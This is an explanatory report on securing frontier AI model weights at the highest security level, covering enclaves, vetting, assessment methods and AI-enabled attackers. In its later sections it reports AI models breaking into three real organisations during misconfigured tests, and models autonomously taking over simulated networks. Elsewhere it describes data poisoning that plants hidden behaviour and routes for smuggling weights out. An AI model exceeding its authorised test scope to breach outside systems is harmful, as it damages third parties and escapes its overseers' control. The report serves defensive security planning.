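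Thiergart's group, the non-profit SL5 Task Force, began work in March 2025. A year later, Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of a standard that turns the highest level into a design. About 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data centre operators contributed to the technical work. The acknowledgements name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though being named doesn't imply endorsing the whole draft.

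Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is a partial overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, meaning it adds guidance to some of the controls and fills in some of the values they leave open. The group plans to add the remaining measures on top of Impact Level 6, an existing US Defense Department baseline.

The draft is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a company to gain more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. This assumption makes it reasonable to disconnect the models from the internet. Disconnecting them would not suit a company that needs revenue from those models to pay for its computers.

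The design has one protected area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to outside networks but can link several of the company's own sites, including offices in places such as San Francisco. According to Thiergart's talk, the network includes offices because leading engineers don't want to move to a data centre in the desert. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic.

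The inner areas are "weight enclaves", which contain the machines that train, run or examine the protected models. Each enclave must fit in a single facility. It runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code inside it interactively. Less dangerous models and most experiments stay outside the enclaves.

Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, much as at SL4. The draft sets no figure, because the right limit depends on the size of the model and the attacker. To work within a low limit, it suggests that the enclave could remove the model's written reasoning and send out only its answers, or send a plan for an experiment that a weaker model outside could carry out. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the useful output.

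The limit also has to cover every route out. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that thieves could move weights through the main network, the separate networks engineers use to manage the machines, or covert channels.

### Rooms, staff and chips

All equipment on the SL5 Network must sit in "red zones", which follow ICD 705, the US government's directive for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier that blocks sound and radio signals. Wireless devices are banned, and so are windows unless safety codes require them. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from slipping in behind an authorised person. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes where secret material is out in the open, and within 15 where it is locked away.

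Inside the enclaves, the racks that process protected models need their own shielding. The specification requires 100 decibels, which cuts the power of an escaping signal by a factor of ten billion. Meeting it could take a huge amount of work. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026), a standard cabinet holds 32 graphics processors, and the Anthropic and Amazon site in Indiana runs the equivalent of 471,000 high-end ones. At 32 per cabinet, a site that size would need about 14,700 shielded cabinets, each with openings for power and probably liquid cooling. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a weaker specification would be enough.

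The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for custodians of the weights. Everyone completes a background form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and people at the top two levels also have interviews and reference checks. Staff at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts, and custodians accept restrictions on what they do after leaving. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Oddly, RAND's benchmark for SL3, a lower security level, has a company screen people with access to the weights more often, every six months. The two kinds of check may differ, though, and the draft adds intensive monitoring of custodians.

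Only SenL-5 staff may enter a red zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. The draft doesn't resolve the problem this creates for ordinary researchers. Every computer on the SL5 Network is in a red zone, so they would need either a custodian's clearance or a custodian escorting them all day. The first option would enlarge the group the company most wants to keep small, and the second would require many escorts.

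Thiergart and colleagues also want AI chips that protect the weights even after an attacker has taken over the rest of the server. The chip itself should control what can read its memory, encrypt whatever it sends to other chips, run only signed code and resist tampering. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips fall short because they rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, and because commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks.

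Even with signed code, an attacker who controls the server might leak data by running approved operations in an unapproved order. The chip could check the order, or the company could merge many operations into one program and verify it as a whole. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work for all the tasks a developer needs.

### A training run behind the air gap

Suppose the researcher from the earlier levels wants to train a new model at SL5. Under the draft, the job would go roughly as follows:

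1. The training data arrive in a staging area that is physically separate from the company's internal systems. Software looks for malicious content, and people review at least a sample of what it flags.
2. She writes the training program in a red-zone office and tries it on a small, low-risk model.
3. The company tests the program and signs it. Two people approve the operation, at least one of them a custodian.
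4. The program enters the weight enclave. The chips check its signature, prove their identities to one another and encrypt the data they exchange.
5. The run begins, and she receives summaries, such as the model's error rate, over the slow connection.
6. The finished weights stay in the enclave. If another site needs them, staff copy them to encrypted drives and carry them there.

She would notice the change most at the fifth step. If the run fails, she can't open a session on the machine and try different fixes. She has to reproduce the fault outside, correct the program and send it back through testing and signing, while thousands of expensive chips may sit idle.

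Training across several sites is much harder. In one common arrangement, each site works through different examples and calculates a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. The sites combine their gradients, update the weights and repeat. For a one-terabyte model, a gradient could also be about a terabyte, and sending it once would take 20 years at the data-rate limit RAND gives as an example for SL4.

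A courier who delivers a terabyte a day matches a connection of 93 megabits a second, over 7,000 times the SL4 example, but each delivery is slow to arrive. If a training run needed 100,000 updates, a modest number chosen for illustration, and each update had to wait for a daily delivery, the run would take 274 years. The draft offers a speculative workaround for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks. Each site would train on its own and exchange gradients once a day. Developers would have to test whether the resulting model is as good.

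The draft forbids direct network connections between enclaves, although a fast, encrypted link would be far more convenient. Encryption would stop someone who taps the cable, but an intruder inside one enclave could still use the link to send the weights out at full speed.

How much this matters depends on how large a single site can be. The Indiana site draws an estimated 751 megawatts, so a company with a similar site could do a great deal of training in one place. But a single site is easier to sabotage. Help Net Security reports that Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, and that debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. A company can store spare copies of its weights in other enclaves, but a destroyed training site is harder to replace.

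### Serving a finished model

A data centre that only runs finished models avoids most of these difficulties. Thiergart's talk in May 2025 left open whether companies could continue inference (running a trained model to get answers) at SL5 at all. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that they could, within limits, and that such a centre can be built today with proven technologies.

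RAND's design uses data diodes, hardware links that carry data in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other, so nothing can travel back. A centre could receive questions through one diode and send answers through another. An intruder could not take anything out through the incoming link, but could still disguise the weights as answers and send them through the outgoing one, so the centre also has to control what reaches that link.

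RAND divides the system into strictly separate parts and checks how data pass between them using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design follows its specification. It also removes every feature the centre doesn't need, down to the circuits. The proofs can't detect errors in the specification itself or rule out a chip that someone altered in the factory.

| | Developing a model | Serving a finished model |
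|---|---|---|
| Weights | Change throughout training | Stay the same |
| Software | Changes as research proceeds | Fixed |
| Incoming data | Huge collections from many sources | Mainly users' requests |
| People | Researchers who need flexible access | Operators with restricted physical access |
| Links between sites | Sometimes essential for training | Unnecessary if the model fits in one centre |

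Keeping the software unchanged makes the biggest difference. Engineers can spend months proving that a small program is safe if it will then run for years without modification, but a researcher's daily changes would keep making the proof obsolete.

This explains much of the difference from RAND's 2024 verdict, which covered all of SL5, including the online services that AI companies sell. RAND recommends the new centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that limited connectivity and fixed software make them unsuitable for general use. "Can be built" here means the necessary technology exists. RAND still calls for detailed design and prototypes, which could reveal problems that a paper design does not.

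*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes using a method called STPA to plan an AI data centre that could withstand attacks by a state. The method starts from the losses the designers want to prevent and works back to constraints on each part of the system. Comer and Young found that it helped settle arguments about security by considering what users needed, but that getting the details right required experts in each subject.

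A secure inference centre protects a model only after it arrives, so it can't help if a state copies the weights during training. The centre is most useful for a model that is found to be dangerous only after training, provided nobody has stolen it by then.

### The case for starting early

The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to start operating at SL5 quickly, but doesn't ask them to do so now. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* sets a target of three to six months from the decision, while the draft standard says within six. The group expects that, without a special effort, SL5 will come too late for the first systems that automate AI research.

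Chips are one reason the preparation takes so long. A manufacturer has to include security features before it finalises the design, well before the chips go on sale. A customer who asks for them after the design is final has to wait for a later generation. Buildings also need early planning, because a company can't easily add continuous shielding and secure entrances to a hall already full of running machines.

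Companies also have to complete the lower levels. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. RAND generally recommends doing one level well before investing in the next, but it advises companies that need to climb several levels within a few years to start the slowest measures from the higher levels while they work on the lower ones.

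Thiergart and colleagues aim to make SL5 available by 2028 or 2029, but the situation the draft is meant for was already close in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its research threshold. A company that chose SL5 then would have had no finished standard to follow and probably no suitable chips to buy.

Nevo proposes a national effort in the United States lasting two to three years. He argues that companies will invest too little in security by themselves. The White House would coordinate the agencies, with tasks including the following:

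- The National Security Agency would help companies audit their software, which can run to billions of lines.
- DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop tools to rewrite insecure software and prove that programs are safe.
- The Commerce Department would map the supply chain for AI hardware and software, including shipping routes where someone could tamper with parts.
- The Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot centres for inference, then lead construction of full-scale sites.
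- Intelligence and military agencies would attack important AI systems every three months, using zero-days, break-ins and employees' logins.

The government would own the full-scale sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories. Builders would start with the pilot sites so that they could find mistakes cheaply. The pilot sites could also take in a model at short notice if its developer discovered it was dangerous.

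Nevo says that developing these tools would not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use them until the need arises. This is true of the daily restrictions, which slow research the most. But a company can only use a secure building that already exists, so it has to pay for much of the construction before it knows whether it will need the building.

### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues admit that private companies may not be able to vet staff well enough. Companies' background checks use sources they can lawfully consult, which presumably exclude most of what intelligence agencies know about foreign spies. Classified contracts, information sharing or new laws could give companies more help with vetting. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely companies can monitor employees.

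Relying on government clearances would create other problems. Thiergart says in a talk that the US process is too slow for the industry and that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Nevo suggests changing employment law to allow stricter checks, citing the rules for nuclear sites as a precedent. Neither has a complete answer, because a company that excluded foreign staff would lose many of its best engineers, and private checks might miss a spy.

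Screening incoming data may be even harder. Attackers can place text in public sources that gives a model hidden behaviour after training. Research described by Help Net Security found that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant however large the training set is. To use invented numbers, if 500 examples were enough and a filter caught 99 per cent, the attacker would have to plant 50,000, which is still very few among billions of documents. The draft calls robust detection an unsolved research problem and says the best available defences are not enough against sophisticated attackers.

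The draft requires companies to isolate and screen the data anyway, and to record which version of the filter checked each item so that they can check it again when detection improves. These steps are worthwhile, but the recheck could come too late for a model that has already been trained on the poisoned examples.

The group is also unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand an attack by a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, that would rule out relaxing the restrictions on training across sites. It would also cast doubt on the San Francisco office, because researchers there depend on the same kind of connection. The company might then have to choose between a weaker design and moving its engineers to the data centre.

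### Cost, speed and scrutiny

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. That covers all construction, and large AI data centres are expensive anyway. Help Net Security puts the price of one planned for the United Arab Emirates at $30 billion. Whether SL5 is worth building depends on the extra cost of the security, which nobody seems to have estimated well. If it were $10 billion, and SL5 cut the chance of theft by 20 percentage points, the extra spending would be worthwhile if a theft would do more than $50 billion of harm.

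A company might still refuse, since much of that harm would fall on others. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations to companies that reach a high level, which would reduce the financial disadvantage. But building regulations also protect the public, so a government that waives them in exchange for security needs to be sure it is getting that security.

The loss of speed is a stronger objection. Thiergart warned that dividing information as strictly as US intelligence programmes do would make AI research prohibitively slow. The draft tries to avoid this by allowing quick experiments outside the enclaves. There, AI systems can write and run code that people haven't fully reviewed, as long as it stays in confined environments with few privileges. This should help with ordinary research on small models.

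It helps much less with work that needs the weights of the most capable model. Researchers who study how a model works internally, partly to find out whether it is safe, would have to work inside an enclave, with no interactive coding. The rules could slow some safety research more than the work that makes models more capable. Companies could reduce this delay by preparing approved tools for these researchers early.

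SL5 would also make it harder for outsiders to see what a company is doing. An independent evaluator would need a clearance or an escort and could take little data away. The company's own security chief would certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that provides meaningful assurance compared with government approval. If the government owned the site, government inspectors could enter more easily, but the public might learn even less.

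A company could keep its building's defences secret and still let evaluators question the model through the same narrow interface its own staff use, then publish their findings. That would be enough for tests that need only questions and answers. Evaluators would depend on the company's cooperation to inspect the weights or to check what it does with a model it never releases.

### Progress since the draft

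Official bodies have begun to take an interest. NIST (2026) included Thiergart's presentation of the SL5 overlay in its workshop on AI data centre security, in the same session as a talk on RAND's SL3 standard. In July 2026 it published the first public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centres with the supercomputers they grew out of and makes basic recommendations.

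NIST's draft is voluntary and much less demanding than SL5. It could still matter because earlier NIST publications have become requirements in government contracts, as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes. A common baseline would also be useful because the most widely used security standards were not designed for AI training, as the Foundation for American Innovation found.

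MATS's *Guy*, a profile of one of the draft's contributors, says the task force is building prototypes of SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. These prototypes are the nearest thing to a finished SL5 facility. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes the group's research programme, which includes the next version of the standard, guidance on implementing it and simple custom hardware where existing products fall short.

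## Checking whether a company has reached a level

When a company says it has reached a security level, it is predicting that certain attackers would fail. An assessor can't observe this directly and has to infer it from what the company has built and what happens when people attack it. RAND's 2024 report set up no way to certify companies, but a sound assessment could go roughly as follows:

1. List the systems in scope, including every copy of the weights, and name the attackers the company claims to stop.
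2. Compare the company's measures with the benchmark.
3. Decide whether any substitutes do the same job.
4. Look for routes to the weights that the measures don't cover.
5. Have a red team attack the system and try to get data out.

### From inventory to attack

A model is rarely stored as one file in one place. During training, the company regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let training resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. The assessor should list checkpoints along with backups, compressed versions and copies at cloud providers' sites.

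An assessment should also cover versions of a model that the company never releases. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on protecting the models that AI companies use internally, describes several kinds. For instance, staff may test a version without safeguards or study one that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief might prefer either to the public model. According to the essay, Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report appears to group such versions under the name of the model they came from. That grouping is reasonable in a public document, but an assessor needs to know where each version is.

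Comparing measures with the benchmark takes the most work. RAND's 2026 version of SL3 has 262 controls, and a written policy shows only what the company intends. If the policy says access to the weights expires, the assessor should pick some old accounts at random and check whether they still have access.

Companies will want to replace some measures with their own. The payment card industry already allows this, according to the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). A firm that struggles with a requirement may use an alternative if it can show that the alternative achieves the same objective.

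An assessor would have to judge each substitute against each type of attacker. Suppose a company lets 40 people copy the weights, twice SL3's limit, but requires two senior executives to approve each copy instead of one. This may be a fair substitute against a dishonest employee, but it is a poor one against a crime syndicate, which has twice as many accounts to try to take over and may find a flaw that bypasses the approvals. Companies also have a reason to offer something cheaper and call it equivalent, so they should have to prove that it is.

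Next, the assessor looks for ways around the defences. The networks that engineers use to manage AI machines are a good place to start, because an intruder who controls one may be able to spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation also found that the networks linking AI chips lack points where security tools could inspect the traffic, and that ordinary monitoring may not keep up with its volume. A lack of alarms inside the cluster is therefore weak evidence that no intruder is there.

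For the last step, the company could place a decoy file of random numbers, the same size as the model, beside the real weights and ask the red team to get it out. This tests the output limits and the alarms without moving the real weights. It also shows how much of the file the red team got out before anyone noticed, which is more useful than a pass or fail.

### One forgotten copy

Suppose a company has applied every SL3 measure to the systems it knows hold its weights. Staff use the model through narrow interfaces, the output limits work, and a red team has tried for three months to steal the weights and failed. But eight months earlier, an engineer testing a new data centre copied a late checkpoint to a storage account there. The project ended, the engineer changed teams, and nobody deleted the copy. About 300 employees can still open the account with an ordinary login.

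An assessor who inspected only the systems on the company's list would find nothing wrong when comparing the company's measures with the benchmark. A red team whose contract covered only those systems would miss the problem too. But a criminal who steals any one of the 300 logins can download the checkpoint, in minutes on a fast connection, so the company's real protection is closer to SL1 than to SL3.

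The company never met the SL3 benchmark, which allows weights in only a few centrally managed locations. It mistakenly trusted its own inventory. An assessor can check the inventory against records that nobody prepared for the audit, such as storage logs. If the logs show that the company wrote 412 checkpoint files, including copies, and it can account for deleting 405 and keeping six, one file is unaccounted for. Searching every storage system for very large files may also work, but it could miss a copy that someone has compressed, split up or sent to a supplier.

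### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company's statement | Which attackers the company claims to stop | Whether the claim is true |
| Comparison with the benchmark | The measures exist on the systems examined | Whether they are enough and cover every copy |
| Automated scan | The scanner found no flaw it recognises | Zero-days, bribery and anything outside the scan |
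| Failed red-team attack | One team failed, given its skill, time and rules | Whether another team would fail |
| No known theft | Nobody has noticed and disclosed a theft | Whether one has happened |

A failed attack is the most direct evidence that the defences work, but one failure proves little. Suppose that every full-strength operation has the same independent chance, p, of stealing the weights. The chance that n operations all fail is

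(1 − p)ⁿ

An assessor needs to see five such operations fail in a row to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than half would succeed, because five straight failures would have only about a 3 per cent chance (0.5⁵) if half succeeded. The assessor needs 14 straight failures to be equally confident that fewer than one in five would succeed. Fourteen operations at RAND's ceiling for OC3 would cost $14 million and occupy 140 professionals for several months.

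The attempts also have to be independent, which they aren't if the same team tries the same ideas again. If the company fixes flaws between tests, its security improves, but the earlier results describe the system as it was before the fixes. Red teams are therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at measuring how secure a company is.

An assessor can learn more from a real theft. If a small criminal group steals the weights, the company can hardly keep claiming that it stops crime syndicates. But a theft by a state's top-priority operation doesn't contradict a claim to SL3. A theft is less clear evidence against SL4, because RAND expects some OC4 operations to succeed even against a system that meets the level. One theft might be consistent with SL4 if many other attempts had failed.

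If a company knows of no theft, that is weak evidence that none has happened, especially when the likely thieves are skilled enough to stay hidden for years. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that someone has stolen the weights. If the company would detect 90 per cent of thefts and knows of none, the estimate falls to about 2 per cent. If it would detect only 30 per cent, because the likely thief is a state, the estimate falls only to about 15 per cent.

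Victims do miss intrusions. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed. Anthropic hadn't noticed either until it went back through old test records after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

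### Why SL4 and SL5 are hardest to check

Few organisations could stage a realistic test above SL3. At RAND's maximum budgets, five failed attempts could cost $50 million at OC4 and $5 billion at OC5. Private testers also can't do everything a state would. They can't lawfully intercept phone traffic or threaten an employee's family, and they are unlikely to own a large stock of zero-days.

An assessor can partly solve this problem by giving the testers what a state might have obtained. The team starts with full control of one security layer, instead of searching for a zero-day, and tries to get past the rest. Repeating the exercise for each of SL4's four layers may reveal hidden dependencies between them, and it costs far less than a full operation. But it doesn't show how likely a state is to break all four.

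Governments have more capable testers. Mitch and colleagues suggest giving AI developers wider access to government penetration testing, in which authorised attackers look for weaknesses. Governments also have classified intelligence on attackers that AI developers lack, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An agency might still refuse to use its best zero-days in a test, because that could reveal them.

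Government systems may not be a reliable model either. In June 2026 US Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Constantin (2026) makes clear in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* that this was an authorised test, not an outside breach. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* explains that Warner was repeating what a general had told him privately, and that the National Security Agency has made no official statement. If the account is roughly right, a company could match the government's rules for secret systems, as SL5 requires, and still fail a good test.

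Publishing a full account of the alarms, the people with access and the flaws that testers found would help an attacker, particularly one with a state's resources. A company could instead publish the level it claims, the systems and insiders covered, who tested them, when, and whether the testers got through. It could give the details to a government body in confidence. The public would then have to trust the assessor, so the assessor's independence matters more than it does at lower levels.

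### Lessons from other industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States enforces security in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They concluded that an enforcement scheme needs four elements, and that companies comply less when any of them is weak.

| Element | What it involves | What happened where it was weak |
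|---|---|---|
| Institutional capacity | Legal authority, money and expert staff | The health department's investigative staff shrank by 30 per cent from 2010 to 2023 while complaints and incidents rose |
| Security requirements | Clear standards to check against | Officials went more than a decade without updating cybersecurity guidance for chemical sites |
| Verification | Audits, inspections, reports and scans | Defence contractors vouched for themselves, and auditors later found basic measures missing |
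| Enforcement | Fines, loss of licences or contracts, and publicity | Some electricity companies did not fully follow standards that were still voluntary |

Other sectors' experience with verification is the most relevant to AI companies. The US health department at first relied mainly on self-assessment by organisations that hold health records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found many lacked basic safeguards. In 2019 auditors found some defence contractors didn't even have multifactor login, which is an SL1 measure. Many defence contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

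Outside checks can also fail. Researchers who evaluated the scanning tools used to issue payment card certificates found that some tools missed known flaws, so firms with serious weaknesses still received certificates.

Nuclear regulators have stronger powers. Operators need a licence to run a plant and must report events that could compromise security, and inspectors concentrate on plants with repeated or serious problems. AI is more like nuclear power than health care in the number of organisations to regulate. Only a few companies build frontier models, whereas the US health privacy law covers more than a million organisations. A regulator with a modest staff could therefore inspect every leading AI developer thoroughly.

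Mitch and colleagues could not determine which scheme produces the best security, because little information about security outcomes is public. Their evidence is mostly about what makes companies follow rules, which may not be enough to stop thieves.

They outline four options for AI. A government regulator that can inspect, test and penalise developers would probably bring the most security and the heaviest burden. The government could instead approve developers that want federal customers, or the industry could set up its own certification body. The mildest option leaves companies to regulate themselves with some government help. Of the three formal schemes, only the first is well suited to checking SL4 or SL5, because only it includes attacks by government testers and explicit goals for stopping state attackers.

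Any of these schemes would also need a standard to audit against. The Foundation for American Innovation compared widely used security standards, including SP 800-53 and SOC 2 (a common basis for auditing service companies), with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It found that operators lack a consistent, proven basis for assurance and must either treat these sites like ordinary data centres or improvise their own controls.

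The industry has no shared vocabulary for events such as stolen weights or a sabotaged training run, so two companies could both report "no serious incidents" and mean different things. RAND's SL3 standard, published six months after the gap analysis, provides a common list of controls but is too new to have much of a track record.

### Where companies stand in late 2026

Most of the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it was activating its ASL-3 protections. That standard does not require protection against sophisticated insiders, so meeting it would not be enough to reach SL3.

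*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also describes security measures associated with SL4. One allows machines to run only approved programs. Another limits how fast data can leave, but Anthropic enforces this limit in the network, while SL4 requires it in hardware. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, but it has published less about them. A company can evidently adopt parts of SL4 before it has finished SL3, so its most advanced measures don't reliably show which level it has reached.

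Outside assessors have published much less, and no audit that places a leading developer at one of RAND's levels appears to be public. Some developers' policies refer to general standards such as SOC 2, but a company could pass an audit against one of these without anyone counting its model checkpoints.

Bengio and colleagues concluded that security varies across the industry. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. (They presumably did not count the 2023 leak of Llama.)

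The remaining evidence is informed guesses. Thiergart informally estimated that most leading developers were still moving towards SL3. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly that level. That much progress is plausible, but the essay cites no audit or measurements to support its estimate. It also argues that Anthropic's mistakes in the spring of 2026 showed that baseline security was low. The two judgements are compatible only if "roughly SL3" describes the measures companies have introduced, not how reliably those measures work. The leading developers may well have much of SL3 in place, but outsiders can't confirm that any of them has reached it.

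The companies' known security lapses are mostly ordinary. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took information about its technology. Bengio and colleagues also mention intruders in Microsoft's email. In March 2026 Anthropic left details of its unannounced Mythos model in a publicly accessible database, and later that month it accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. These incidents show that well-funded companies still make basic mistakes, though none is known to have exposed weights, which companies presumably guard more carefully than email or draft announcements.

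### Outsiders' access to Claude Mythos Preview

A more serious lapse followed. Anthropic had decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April it gave about 40 organisations access so that they could strengthen their own defences. Tech Brew (2026) reports that members of a private Discord group told Bloomberg they had gained access to the model the same day.

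Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the events behind the intrusion:

1. Hackers compromised LiteLLM, an open-source software tool.
2. A second group of hackers used the compromised tool to break into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models, and allegedly stole about four terabytes of data.
3. The data revealed how Anthropic had named its earlier models.
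4. The Discord group used this information to guess where Mythos was. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to the company's services.

The Next Web reports that the group showed screenshots to Bloomberg and gave a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had spread further.

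According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story two weeks after the launch. Anthropic had therefore either failed to detect the intruders or failed to shut them out. They had reportedly given the model only harmless jobs, such as making websites, to avoid attracting attention.

Nobody is known to have taken the weights, so the incident doesn't refute a company's claim to have reached SL3, which concerns theft. It still raises doubts about such a claim, because the intruders seem to have been a few enthusiasts helped by one person at a supplier, a far weaker group than a crime syndicate. They also got in through outside firms, which SL3's rules for suppliers are meant to prevent.

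David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. He also said that if a random online group had got in, China must have done so already. The group's success shows only that a route was open. A state might have used it too, but nobody has published evidence that one did.

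Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, gives a franker account of its models' break-ins at other organisations. It attributes them partly to "a failure of operational security" and says the company plans an independent review with METR. The misconfigured test environment involved Irregular, a testing firm whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. Even expert testers make mistakes, so a company that hires them has another supplier to check.

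### Do levels turn security into box-ticking?

Critics of fixed requirements often say that companies learn to pass the audit and neglect everything else. A cybersecurity expert told Mitch and colleagues that firms may complete the prescribed steps and assume they are secure. The steps may also be wrong for the site. For example, a rule requiring a fence around dangerous chemicals makes little sense for a laboratory on an open university campus, where controlling entry to one building would work better.

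The forgotten checkpoint shows how this could happen at an AI company. A security team with 262 controls to document may spend the month before the audit on missing paperwork when it should be looking for old copies of the weights. Rating security with a single number adds to the temptation, because the number is easy to advertise and a company just short of SL3 has a strong incentive to prioritize the gaps that the assessor will see first.

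Promises with no measurable standard are even easier to meet on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a company that cites RAND's report and promises to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The evaluation gave the policy a zero for quantitative protection thresholds. No outsider could show that the company had broken this promise, because it sets no date for "eventually" and no test for "extremely difficult". The defence contractors had made firmer promises and still lacked multifactor login, which a basic checklist would have caught.

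So the criticism is a good argument against relying on a checklist alone, but not against having levels. A checklist helps a company that lacks basic measures by making it adopt them, while a company with an excellent security team may lose time it would have spent better. Judging by outcomes would suit the second company better, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether its choices work.

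Many of the schemes that Mitch and colleagues studied mix the two approaches. For model weights, a sensible mixture would require a few measures, such as hardware login keys and a full inventory of copies, and allow justified substitutes for the rest. The results of test attacks should override the checklist, so a company fails if the red team gets the decoy file out of the building, even if all 262 controls are in place.

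## When attackers use AI, or are AI

RAND's categories describe an attacking operation by its people, time and money, and the feasibility scores estimate what such an operation could do in 2024. AI changes what an operation can do with those resources. Suppose a lone professional with $10,000, an OC2 attacker, uses a model to do in weeks what used to take ten professionals several months. Either he now counts as OC3, or he is still OC2 and that category has become more dangerous.

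### Does the attacker move, or the category?

RAND's wording allows both answers. An operation belongs in a category if it is roughly comparable to the description, and someone who does the work of ten professionals is arguably comparable to ten professionals. But he is still one person with $10,000, which is what the OC2 row describes.

Suppose a company has had every SL2 measure in place since 2024 and, to use invented numbers, 1,000 OC2 attackers and 20 OC3 groups might target it. Then 600 of the OC2 attackers get a model that makes them as effective as a syndicate. If those 600 are reclassified as OC3, SL2 keeps its meaning. The company can still stop the 400 who remain in OC2, but it now faces 620 OC3 attackers, whom it never claimed to stop. If the 600 stay in OC2, the company can no longer stop most OC2 attackers, so it loses SL2 even though its security measures haven't changed.

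The chance of a theft is the same under both readings, but different people have to act. Under the first, the company has to notice that it needs a higher level. Under the second, whoever maintains the benchmark has to add measures to SL2. The worst outcome is that the company advertises SL2 on the first reading while a regulator relies on the second, and neither acts.

RAND's individual scores suggest that AI would help attackers more with some methods than with others. A strong model might raise OC2's score for zero-days from 2 to OC3's 4, but it would help little with bribery, which takes money and someone to bribe. A professional with a good model may therefore be OC3 against the company's software but still OC2 against its staff.

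### Simulated attacks on company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures attacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over by itself. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A later version of the model finished it twice as many times, and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts.

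| Range | Model | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
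| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Last Ones is an easy target because it has weak defences and deliberately planted flaws. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate on this particular network. A model with a true success rate of 78 per cent would have only about a 5 per cent chance of such a run.

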